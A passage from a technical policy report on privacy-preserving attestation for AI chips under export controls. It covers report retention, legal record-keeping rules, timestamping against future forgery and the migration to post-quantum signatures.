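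In the earlier toy group signature, the report contained the numbers 16 and 6, and the 16 revealed the random number, 4, that hid credential 8 inside the 6. A chip following the voting designs would publish only the 6 and privately send the 8 and the 4 to the authority. The authority would check them and return a signed receipt for the 6. Verifiers would reject reports without a receipt, so an owner could not skip this step.

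The private channel then becomes the weak point. If the chip sends the values over a network using ordinary encryption, an eavesdropper can record them and break the encryption later. A one-time pad, which is a list of random bits that both sides hold and use only once, would prevent this. The pad must be as long as all the messages combined, so daily 64-byte reports for 416 weeks would need about 186 kilobytes per chip, which a manufacturer could load at the factory.

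**Opening through a private table.** A simpler design would use ordinary signatures. At the factory, the chip generates a random key pair for each day of its working life, or 2,912 pairs in 416 weeks. The authority signs a certificate for each public key, with the date but no serial number. It records in a private table which chip owns which key. The chip signs each day's report with that day's private key, then erases the key. To open a report, the authority looks up the public key in its table.

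An attacker with unlimited computing power could not connect two of these reports through their signatures, because the chip made each key from fresh random bits. This protection would fail if the chip derived all its keys from one seed, since the attacker could try every seed. A future break of the signature scheme would allow forgeries but would not reveal which chip signed the old reports. A dated certificate also stops an owner from using one chip to report for ten chips, because verifiers can reject a key that appears twice.

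With ML-DSA-44, the sizes are modest. A public key takes 1,312 bytes and a signature 2,420, so the key, its certificate and the report's signature would add about 6 kilobytes to each report. That is less than a third of the size of the shortest lattice group signature in the earlier comparison. The chip would store about 93 kilobytes of random seeds. Its host would store about 11 megabytes of certificates and would have to delete them after use.

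In return, the chip has no privacy from the authority, and the table becomes as dangerous as a permanent opening key. A thief who copies it can identify every chip in every week it covers. But erasing part of the table is more effective than erasing a weekly opening key, because it leaves no public half from which an attacker could compute the lost data. Two organisations could also hold the table jointly by splitting each chip number into random shares, like the 58 and 46 above. Even a thief with unlimited computing power would then have to steal from both.

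## How long should reports be kept, and in what form?

Once every copy of a report is deleted, nobody can use it to identify the chip that signed it, even if the signature scheme later fails. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips reporting daily, each extra year of storage adds 36.5 million reports that a thief or a future codebreaker could open. Deleting reports after 26 weeks limits the archive to about 18 million, and deleting them after five years limits it to about 183 million. But investigators often learn of a violation long after it happened, when the reports they need may already be deleted.

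### How far back smuggling investigators have looked

Prosecutions for AI chip smuggling give a rough idea of how long a useful window would be. The table shows three American cases.

| Case | Alleged conduct | Charges | Time from first conduct to charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, California | October 2022 to July 2025 | August 2025 | 34 months |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | September 2023 to November 2025 | November 2025 | 26 months |
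| Hao Global, Texas | October 2024 to May 2025 | Guilty plea in October 2025 | 12 months |

A three-year window would have covered all three cases in full. A 26-week window would have been much less useful. In the Florida case, prosecutors say that 400 NVIDIA A100 chips reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. With a 26-week window, reports from those months would have expired by the end of July, four months before the charges. Investigators could have requested the reports earlier, since they had already stopped two further shipments. The table therefore somewhat overstates the window they needed.

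Other cases may require keeping reports for longer. The United States only began restricting exports of AI chips to China in October 2022, so no prosecution could yet reach back much more than four years. The table also omits the schemes that take longest to discover.

Old location reports would help because the sales records in smuggling cases often look normal. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes four prosecutions in which front companies bought the chips legally from American suppliers, and brokers in Southeast Asia then rerouted them. In a case from October 2026, prosecutors allege false paperwork and shipments through third countries (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). A smuggler would probably disconnect a chip before moving it, so the last report before the disconnection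 might be the most useful evidence.

Some violations are easier to catch as they happen. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that three people at the server maker Super Micro face charges of smuggling servers to China and using fake equipment to deceive an American inspector. Fake servers can't sign reports, so if a scheme lets verifiers count how many different chips report each day, they could notice the missing chips immediately, without an archive.

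### Laws that affect retention

American exporters already have to keep records for five years under *Part 762* of the export control rules enforced by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The five years run from the latest of several events, including the export, any known re-export or diversion, and the end of the transaction. If a company exports a chip in January 2027 and knows that the buyer re-exported it in 2030, it has to keep the records until 2035. After that, the company still needs written permission to destroy any record that a government agency has asked for, even informally.

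The regulation doesn't mention chip reports, but it covers records "pertaining to" exports and known diversions. That probably includes a location report that an exporter collects to check for smuggling, but probably not a cloud customer's routine firmware check. The exporter would have to keep the original of any covered report, or a complete copy that nobody could alter, so it couldn't remove the encrypted identity until the five years were over.

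Longer deadlines for prosecution may create pressure to keep records for longer. In April 2026, *Mackenzie, Castro Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (Office of Rep. Ryan Mackenzie, 2026) announced a bill to extend the limit for export-control violations from five years to ten. Husted and Warner (2026) proposed the same change in the Senate in *To provide for a ten-year statute of limitations for export control violations*. According to the law firm Sidley (2024), Congress had already doubled the limit to ten years for almost all sanctions violations and some export-control violations. The Treasury then extended its record-keeping rule for sanctions to ten years.

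The Chip Security Act could create a large archive of chip reports, but it sets no retention period and no duty to delete them. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which proposed adding the Act to the House's annual defence bill, would let the Commerce Department record the location and current user of every chip the Act covers. It would also require the department to prioritise confidentiality and cybersecurity when developing later versions of the security mechanisms, and a retention limit would be one way to do that.

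Anonymous reports couldn't provide a record of where each chip is. Commerce might not need chip reports at all, because on-site audits are one alternative to location pings. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that these audits need only be "periodic", which could give owners time to hide evidence before an inspector arrives. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach three chip-export bills to the defence bill, so the final text could still change.

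Once its rules for high-risk AI systems take effect, the European Union's AI Act will require companies to keep those systems' logs for at least six months. The logs record events such as when someone used the system. They don't normally include attestations from the chips the system runs on, so the six-month minimum would apply to attestations only if a company added them to the logs.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, lets an organisation keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as it needs the data for the purpose it holds it for. It sets no fixed number of years. Personal data is information about an identifiable living person. Most data-centre chips belong to companies, so a report on a chip's firmware usually isn't personal data. It could be if a log connected the report to a researcher who had rented the chip under their own name.

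Whether a report counts as personal data may also depend on who has it. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data with the names replaced by codes isn't necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify the people. By that reasoning, the researcher's report could be personal data for the opening authority but not for an ordinary verifier. The GDPR takes available technology into account, so a practical attack on the signature could turn part of an old archive into personal data.

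### What to keep after checking a report

The verifier can keep only the verdict by checking each report when it arrives, recording whether it passed, and deleting it. An auditor can later count the passes and failures, but has to trust the verifier's record because the reports are gone. If researchers discover in 2030, for example, that an approved firmware version had a serious flaw, the auditor won't be able to tell from the list of passes how many reports came from chips running it.

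To make its verdicts easier to check, the verifier can keep a 32-byte hash of each report and leave the report itself with the chip's owner, as in Cankaya's design. Hashes for 183 million reports would take less than 6 gigabytes. If an auditor asks for a report, the owner can't substitute a different one because its hash wouldn't match. An owner could still claim to have lost an incriminating report, so the rules would have to treat a missing report as a violation.

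When the window closes, the holder of a report in the Boneh–Boyen–Shacham scheme could delete the three points that encrypt the chip's credential and keep the rest. But verifiers need those points to check the signature, so the rest of the report would become an unsigned statement. The holder could check the signature before deleting the points and certify that it was valid, but auditors would then have to trust the holder. In the compact lattice schemes, the holder would also have to delete the proof's commitments, because they hide the identity only as long as Module-LWE is hard.

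A designer might avoid this problem by dividing the signature into two parts:

1. The permanent part would prove that the chip has a valid credential, using an untagged BBS proof. It would also contain a perfectly hiding commitment to the chip's identity.
2. The removable part would encrypt the identity for the opening authority and prove that it matches the commitment.

Verifiers would reject any new report that lacked either part. After the window closed, the holder could delete the second part, and auditors could still check the first. The first part, which would be kept permanently, would hide the chip's identity unconditionally, but someone would still have to design the complete scheme and prove it secure.

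The holder can encrypt each week's reports with a fresh random key, then erase the key when the retention window closes. Erasing the key makes every encrypted backup unreadable at once, so technicians don't have to find and delete 700,000 reports on each disk. It also hides the reports' contents, which erasing an opening key does not. An ordinary cipher such as AES has no public key from which an attacker could compute the erased one, and a 256-bit key is long enough to resist a quantum search.

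An auditor with access to the key can do everything the original reports allow until the window closes, and nothing with them afterwards. The holder could use a separate key for each report to preserve evidence in a particular case without keeping the whole week. A week of keys would take only about 22 megabytes.

The holder can replace individual reports with daily totals for each region and firmware version. An auditor could see that 99,400 reports arrived from a declared fleet of 100,000 chips, but not which chips failed to report. Small totals can still reveal individual chips. If one region's total falls from 41 to 40 on the day a company moves one chip, anyone who knows about the move can tell which chip made the difference. Combining small groups or adding random noise to the totals would reduce this risk.

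| What the holder keeps | What an auditor can still do | What an attacker could learn after a break |
|---|---|---|
| Full reports | Recheck signatures, and trace chips while the authority has its key | Contents and chips |
| Verdicts only | Count passes and failures | The same counts |
| Hashes, with reports left to the owner | Recheck any report the owner produces | Little without the owner's copy |
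| Contents without the signature | Study firmware and locations, trusting the holder | Contents, and perhaps the chip from those contents |
| Permanent half of a divided signature | Recheck that a genuine chip signed | Contents, but not the chip from the signature |
| Encrypted reports, key erased | Nothing | Nothing unless the cipher fails |
| Totals | Follow trends and compare them with declarations | Possibly chips in small groups |

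How long to keep reports depends on what they are for. The verifier can spot a violation of an approved-firmware rule as soon as a report arrives, so a few weeks should be enough to investigate. For smuggling, the three prosecutions support keeping location reports for about three years, in an archive encrypted with weekly keys. After that, keeping only hashes and totals would probably be enough, except for reports that belong to an open case. Anyone subject to the five-year export rule would have to keep the records covered by that rule for longer.

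### Copies that remain

Deleting or encrypting the official archive does not affect copies that others already hold. A foreign government that runs a verification server could keep its copies after promising to erase them, and eavesdroppers may hold copies that no deletion agreement covers.

Owners can limit the number of copies by sending fewer full reports. A server inside the data centre could check the reports and send only their hashes to the outside verifier. The verifier would then request a random one per cent of the reports in full. The owner couldn't change those reports because it had already committed to their hashes. Over five years, a hostile verifier could collect about 1.8 million reports instead of 183 million.

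However, the verifier would miss many short violations. It would have only a one per cent chance of seeing a violation that appeared in a single daily report. If the violation continued for 100 days, the chance of seeing it at least once would be about 63 per cent.

### When the contents identify the chip

The contents of a report can identify a chip even if the signature doesn't. Suppose the 100,000 chips are spread evenly across 20 sites and 10 firmware versions, and each chip reports at its own fixed minute of the day. The site narrows the possibilities to 5,000 chips, and the firmware version narrows them to 500. Those 500 chips report across the 1,440 minutes of a day, so the time of the report often leaves only one chip.

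If only one chip at a site reports at 03:17, an attacker can link its reports from day to day, though they would need the owner's schedule to identify the chip. A running total of operations since manufacture would be even more revealing, because each report would continue from the previous one. Measurements can also link reports, since any hash that covers a setting unique to one machine works like a serial number.

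Chip makers could prevent much of this with a less detailed report format. Chips could report at random times, and the archive could record only the date. The format could give a region instead of a site, and a range instead of an exact operation count. With four equal regions and 10 equally common firmware versions, each combination would match 2,500 chips. A version installed on only 12 chips would still single them out, so the chip could instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its firmware was on the approved list without revealing the version.

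Less detail also makes investigations harder. If a region covers several countries, reports won't show when a chip crosses a border within it. A regulator looking for smuggling would need regions that follow export-control boundaries, even if some of them contained few chips.

### Forged reports with old dates

The same advance that reveals who made old signatures can also make those signatures useless as evidence. In the Boneh–Boyen–Shacham scheme, anyone who can compute discrete logarithms can find the issuer's secret key, create a new credential and sign a report with an old date. A forger who also knows the nonces and the opening key used in the week of that date can make the report look completely authentic.

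A report made with an invented credential won't open to any real chip, but a forger can also frame a particular chip. To do this, the forger opens one of the chip's genuine reports to get A, one half of its credential, then computes one more logarithm to get the other half, d. An owner accused over an old report could therefore plausibly argue that someone had forged it.

This doubt doesn't restore the chip's anonymity. A government that copied the reports itself in 2027 knows they are genuine, even if it can't prove this to a court. The owner could therefore lose its privacy even though investigators could no longer rely on the reports as evidence.

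A timestamp can preserve a report's value as evidence by proving that it existed before forgery became possible. For the example fleet, it could work like this:

1. At the end of each week, the archive's holder hashes all 700,000 reports and arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree, like the one described earlier for credentials.
2. The holder sends the tree's root to a timestamping service, which signs it with the date.
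3. To prove later that a report belonged to that week, the holder produces the report and the 20 hashes that connect it to the root, which take up 640 bytes.

A forger can't add a report to a closed week without finding one that fits the existing hashes. But the timestamp is also a signature, and someone may eventually break it. If the service used P-256 and an attacker broke that curve in 2031, the attacker could forge timestamps dated 2027.

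The holder therefore needs to renew each timestamp under a stronger scheme before the old one fails. The new timestamp covers the old one and proves that it existed while people could still trust it. If the hash function weakens, the holder must also rehash the reports with a stronger one, because the old hashes no longer guarantee that the contents are unchanged. Evidence Record Syntax, an internet standard from 2007, supports both kinds of renewal. Printing the weekly root in newspapers would avoid relying on the service's signature, but the hash function would still have to be secure.

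People may not know when it is too late to start timestamping reports. If an intelligence agency could already forge credentials on a pairing curve in 2027, a timestamp added in 2028 wouldn't prove that a report from 2027 was genuine. Weekly timestamps would at least stop the agency from adding forged reports to earlier weeks.

Reports can be timestamped and still be deleted later. The holder can hash the permanent and removable parts of a report separately, so that the permanent part stays verifiable after the removable part is deleted. It can also mix a secret random number into each hash. When the window closes, the holder erases the random numbers and the hashes that connect each report to the root, and keeps only the root. Someone with an unauthorised copy of a report then can't use the root to prove that the copy is genuine, unless they saved the proof earlier or had the copy timestamped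 themselves.

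## Can a chip's cryptography be replaced during its working life?

Most of a chip's cryptography can be replaced if the manufacturer prepares for the change before the chip leaves the factory. The firmware that signs attestation reports is usually replaceable, but the fused secrets and the first boot code are permanent. An AI chip that ships in 2027 may still be running in the mid-2030s, when US standards will no longer allow elliptic curves. Replacing the cryptography does not protect reports that the chip has already signed.

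### How long AI chips last

Cloud companies spread the cost of their servers in their accounts over the years they expect them to last. By early 2025, Microsoft and Alphabet estimated up to six years and Meta five and a half. Amazon lengthened its estimate to six years in 2024, then cut it to five for some equipment in 2025 because AI technology was developing so quickly.

AI chips often work for about seven years or longer. Microsoft rented out machines with NVIDIA's K80 processors from 2016 to 2023, and with V100s from 2018 to 2025. Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, said in 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were still fully in use. Other chips fail early. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the GPUs or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. That is about 9 faults per 100 GPUs a year, though some of the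 GPUs may only have needed a restart.

Retired chips can also stay in use under a new owner. The A100s in the Florida smuggling case reached China more than four years after NVIDIA launched that model.

Designers choose a chip's security hardware well before it ships. Google took an unusually short 15 months to design, build and deploy its first AI chip, but a large modern processor often takes two or three years. Once the design goes to the factory, changing the circuits means making a new version of the chip. NVIDIA sent its Rubin designs to the factory in 2025, for shipment in the second half of 2026. A company that finishes a design in 2026 is choosing the hardware that will sign reports until 2033 or later.

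### The deadlines for leaving elliptic curves

*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out the final plan of the US standards agency NIST for replacing RSA and elliptic curves. NIST will deprecate both after 2030 at every approved key size, which means that organisations may keep using them but have to accept the risk (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026). After 2035, NIST's standards will no longer allow either (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). The timetable is for federal agencies, but NIST (2026) suggests that technology suppliers also use it for planning.

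President Trump's June 2026 order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), sets firmer dates for the government's most important systems, which agencies must move to post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. Two days later, Vought (2026), in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, told agencies to move their remaining systems by 2035. The order doesn't mention 2035, and news reports disagree about that date. Matishak and Martin attribute it to the order, while Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the order brought the whole deadline forward from 2035 to 2030.

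National security systems have less time. According to the NSA (2026), all new commercial equipment for them must be able to use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 2027. Older systems that can't are due to be phased out by 2030.

Companies brought their own transition plans forward in December 2026, after weaknesses were disclosed in some current cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI will move their critical systems first and aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Eight companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, supported a faster transition in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), but the statement contains no dates. Google already had a target of 2029, according to Otto. Inquisitr's *OpenAI and Anthropic advance own cryptography deadlines after finding math weaknesses* (2026) reports that Chrome will stop trusting certificate authority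 keys on the P-256 curve from 15 March 2027.

None of these policies requires anonymous signatures, and some may discourage them. Vought wants agencies to move device attestation to post-quantum algorithms so that attackers can't impersonate devices. An ordinary signature such as ML-DSA achieves that, but it identifies the signer's key. The June order also calls for a rule that would make certain government contractors follow NIST's standards by the end of 2030, and those standards include no group signature or DAA scheme. A chip maker with government customers could easily meet every deadline by giving each chip a permanent ML-DSA key, which would make all of that chip's reports traceable.

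The earlier design, with a new key each day and a private table, needs only ordinary signatures, so it would fit these rules better. The NSA's rules call for ML-DSA-87, the largest version of ML-DSA, which has public keys of 2,592 bytes and signatures of 4,627 bytes. The day's key, its certificate and the report's signature would then add about 12 kilobytes to each report, about twice as much as with ML-DSA-44.

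Official deadlines may also be optimistic. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), the draft of NIST's plan, estimates that new algorithms have historically taken 10 to 20 years to go from a published standard to full use. NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in 2024, so at that pace they would be in full use in 2034 at the earliest. No standard exists yet for quantum-safe anonymous signatures, so that period hasn't started for them.

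### Mosca's inequality

The cryptographer Michele Mosca proposed a simple test of whether a migration will finish in time. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years that migration will take, and z the number of years until someone can break the old scheme. Some data will be exposed if

x + y > z.

People keep creating data under the old scheme for y more years, and the last of that data must stay secret for another x years.

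A maker might complete a chip's design at the start of 2026 and ship the chip at the start of 2027. The chip might then retire at the start of 2033, with the archive's holder keeping its last report for another five years. If nobody can replace the chip's signature scheme, y is the 7 years from design to retirement and x is the 5 years in the archive, so the scheme has to last 12 years, until 2038.

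If the break comes early, at the start of 2030, z is only 4 years. Even a late break, at the start of 2036, would be too soon, with z at 10 years. A break in 2036 isn't an extreme assumption, since Vought wrote that a capable quantum computer may appear in the coming decade. If the December warnings about pairing curves are right, a government may already be able to break them, in which case z is close to zero and no retention period would be short enough.

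The chip's owner can use the inequality to work out whether any reports will be exposed, but not how many. The table gives the number of years of reports an attacker could open, assuming that a chip which never switches keeps signing after the break. The example fleet produces 36.5 million reports a year.

| Signature scheme and retention | Break in 2030 | Break in 2036 | Break in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
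| Never replaced, everything kept until 2038 | 6 years | 6 years | None |
| Never replaced, each report deleted after five years | 6 years | 2 years | None |
| Replaced in 2030, everything kept until 2038 | 3 years | 3 years | None |
| Replaced in 2030, each report deleted after five years | 3 years | None | None |

Replacing the scheme in 2030 cuts y from 7 to 4. But if the holder keeps the whole archive until 2038, the last report under the old scheme has to stay secret for eight years instead of five, so x + y is still 12. The switch reduces the number of exposed reports, but the danger ends sooner only if the holder also deletes reports on schedule.

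The table's total of 12 years is a low estimate for two reasons. First, a company may sell the same design for several years. If it ships the last chips in 2029, they will retire in 2035 and their reports will be kept until 2040, which makes the total 14 years. Second, the five-year limit applies only to people who delete their copies. For a hostile government that keeps everything, x is however long the information remains useful.

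### What can change after the chip ships

A fused secret is permanent, but it can support more than one algorithm if it is just a random seed. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, in 2022. Its second version derives both an elliptic-curve key pair and an ML-DSA key pair from the same fused seed.

The manufacturer still has to certify each new public key, and the factory is the safest place to do so. If the chip creates a new identity key years later, it can prove that the key is its own by signing it with the old one. But once someone can break the old scheme, they can forge that signature and register a fake chip. Manufacturers should therefore certify a post-quantum identity key for every chip before shipping it, even if the chip won't need the key for years. The chip could later use that key to join any anonymous scheme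 its firmware supports.

The boot code is in read-only memory, so no update can change it either. It checks the firmware's signature before running the firmware, which determines which updates the chip will accept. If it accepts an elliptic-curve signature alone, someone who can forge one could install firmware that copies out the chip's secrets. With DAA or EPID, they could also use those secrets to find the chip's old reports.

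In its December announcement, the NSA (2026) told organisations to prioritise quantum-resistant firmware signatures and roots of trust because these may be "difficult or impossible to update after acquisition". Organisations that do not could have to buy expensive new hardware. Hurst suggests that buyers ask a vendor to demonstrate how to change the algorithm that checks a device's firmware. They can then find out whether the change requires replacing the board while there is still time to choose another product.

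Attestation firmware is easier to change. The H100 already gets a new attestation key when its firmware changes, but a lattice group signature would need more than a new key. The NSA wants systems to have spare processing power and memory for future algorithms, and the 2024 lattice DAA scheme might need hundreds of kilobytes of spare memory.

An accelerator for ML-DSA might not help much with compact group signatures. It is built to multiply polynomials with 256 coefficients of 23 bits each, while compact group signatures often use polynomials with 128 larger coefficients. Designers who want to support other schemes later could build a more flexible multiplier, but it would take up more space on the chip.

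If the root of trust is too small to do all the calculation, the host can do some of it, as in the 2024 lattice scheme for direct anonymous attestation (DAA). Owners can replace host software at any time, but the chip must already support its own part of the calculation. For example, the TPM's DAA commands work with points on elliptic curves, so new host software can switch between several curve-based schemes but can't switch to a lattice-based one. The host must also be trusted not to identify the chip, which it could do by attaching a serial number to each report.

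Supporting two schemes could also let a hostile verifier ask an upgraded chip for a report under the old scheme and then break it. Vought advises agencies to make sure they can restrict devices to acceptable algorithms. For an anonymous chip, it would be safer to make the restriction permanent, for example by having the chip blow a fuse after the switch that disables the old scheme.

However, owners may be reluctant to change attestation on a working cluster. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) points out that AI supercomputers need almost every component to work, and that one wrong attestation result could mark hardware worth millions as unfit for use. A bug in a new, complicated signature scheme could stop a training run even if the chips were otherwise fine.

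### What current roots of trust support

Post-quantum signatures are beginning to appear in roots of trust, but only the ordinary kind.

| Root of trust | Post-quantum signatures on reports | Anonymous signatures |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | No, it uses the P-384 elliptic curve | No |
| Caliptra, first version | No, it uses P-384 | No |
| Caliptra, second version | Yes, ML-DSA | No |
| TPM 2.0, older chips | No | Optional DAA on elliptic curves |
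| TPM 2.0, newest specification | Yes, ML-DSA | Optional DAA on elliptic curves |

It is less clear what NVIDIA's newer GPUs support, though NVIDIA helped found Caliptra, which suggests that it could adopt the second version. A specification can also be years ahead of the chips in use. Changing the TPM specification, for example, doesn't add ML-DSA to a TPM already soldered to a server's board.

Buyers also need to check what a "post-quantum" label covers. In 2022 the chip maker Infineon introduced a TPM that protected its firmware updates with hash-based signatures but still used RSA and elliptic curves for its ordinary signatures. The first version of Caliptra could likewise check a hash-based signature on its firmware, but not sign a report with one. This protects later updates, but a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could still break the signatures on reports.

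No root of trust in the table offers an anonymous signature that would resist a quantum computer, and customer demand may not produce one soon. The Trusted Computing Group, which adopted DAA, now recommends letting cloud customers verify hardware serial numbers to confirm that their work is running on the promised machine. An AI chip maker that wanted anonymous reports would have to add support for them and probably pay for much of the engineering itself.

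### What a new scheme cannot protect

A replacement scheme protects only later reports. Hurst similarly notes that both ends of an internet connection can upgrade next year, but anyone who recorded today's traffic will still have it. Vought tells agencies to re-encrypt sensitive data they need to keep for a long time. An archive's holder could encrypt its stored reports too, but this wouldn't change the signatures inside them or affect anyone else's copies.

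A chip's later reports could also be exposed if it calculates its new lattice secret from f, the secret it used in its old EPID tags. An attacker who eventually recovers f from an old tag could then calculate the new secret and use it to find the chip's new reports, even if the lattice scheme itself is unbroken. The chip should instead choose the new secret at random. If it has to use its fused seed, it should derive the old and new secrets separately with a one-way function, so that learning one doesn't reveal the seed or the other secret.

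Using both schemes during the transition would also be a mistake. Vought describes hybrid signatures, in which a device signs the same data with an old and a new algorithm and the verifier checks both. A forger then has to break both algorithms. But if both signatures are group signatures, using them together weakens anonymity, because breaking either one identifies the chip.

### Smaller groups during the switch

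A verifier has to know which algorithm signed a report. An eavesdropper who can't read an encrypted report may still be able to identify the algorithm from the report's size, because lattice group signatures are much longer than pairing-based ones. During a migration, the algorithm therefore reveals whether a report came from a chip that has switched, which splits the fleet into two distinguishable groups.

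Suppose the 100,000 chips switch to the new scheme gradually. When the first 100 have switched, each of them is anonymous among only 100 chips. Halfway through, there are two groups of 50,000. The last 100 chips on the old scheme are as exposed as the first 100 were on the new one. If each report also names the chip's region, and there are four regions of equal size, a group of 100 shrinks to about 25. An attacker who knows which rack the operator updated first may be able to trace the earliest new-scheme reports to that rack without breaking the signature.

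Cryptographers often measure this loss of anonymity in bits. An attacker choosing among N equally likely chips has log₂ N bits of uncertainty, which is about 16.6 for the whole fleet. Learning which algorithm a chip uses removes at most one bit on average, and the maximum occurs when exactly half the fleet has switched. But if only 100 chips use that algorithm, the attacker has only 6.6 bits of uncertainty left, a loss of 10. Operators who looked only at the average could miss how badly the migration exposed the first and last chips to switch.

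Some of the division between chips on the old and new schemes may last for years. If 30,000 chips can't support the new scheme, they will stay on the old one until they retire, and their group will shrink as the owner removes chips. The division doesn't make chips easier to identify if the reports already state the GPU model and either all or none of that model's chips can support the new scheme. It matters more if the designers removed the model from the reports to make the chips harder to tell apart. Lattice schemes that need a new group for each production batch would divide the chips further.

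An operator can avoid most of the problem by installing the new scheme well before using it. Over several months, each chip would receive firmware that supports both schemes and join the new group, but keep signing with the old scheme. The whole fleet would then switch on a date set in advance. The new firmware would still change the chip's measurements, so during those months the report should show only that the firmware is on the approved list. Chips that were offline on the switch date would have to update before reporting again.

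Each day of delay adds another 100,000 reports under the old scheme, so a six-month preparation would add about 18 million. That may be acceptable if the old scheme is likely to stay secure until the reports are deleted. If an attacker can already break it, those reports have no anonymity to preserve, and even the first 100 chips to switch would be better hidden in their small group than among the 99,900 still using the old scheme.
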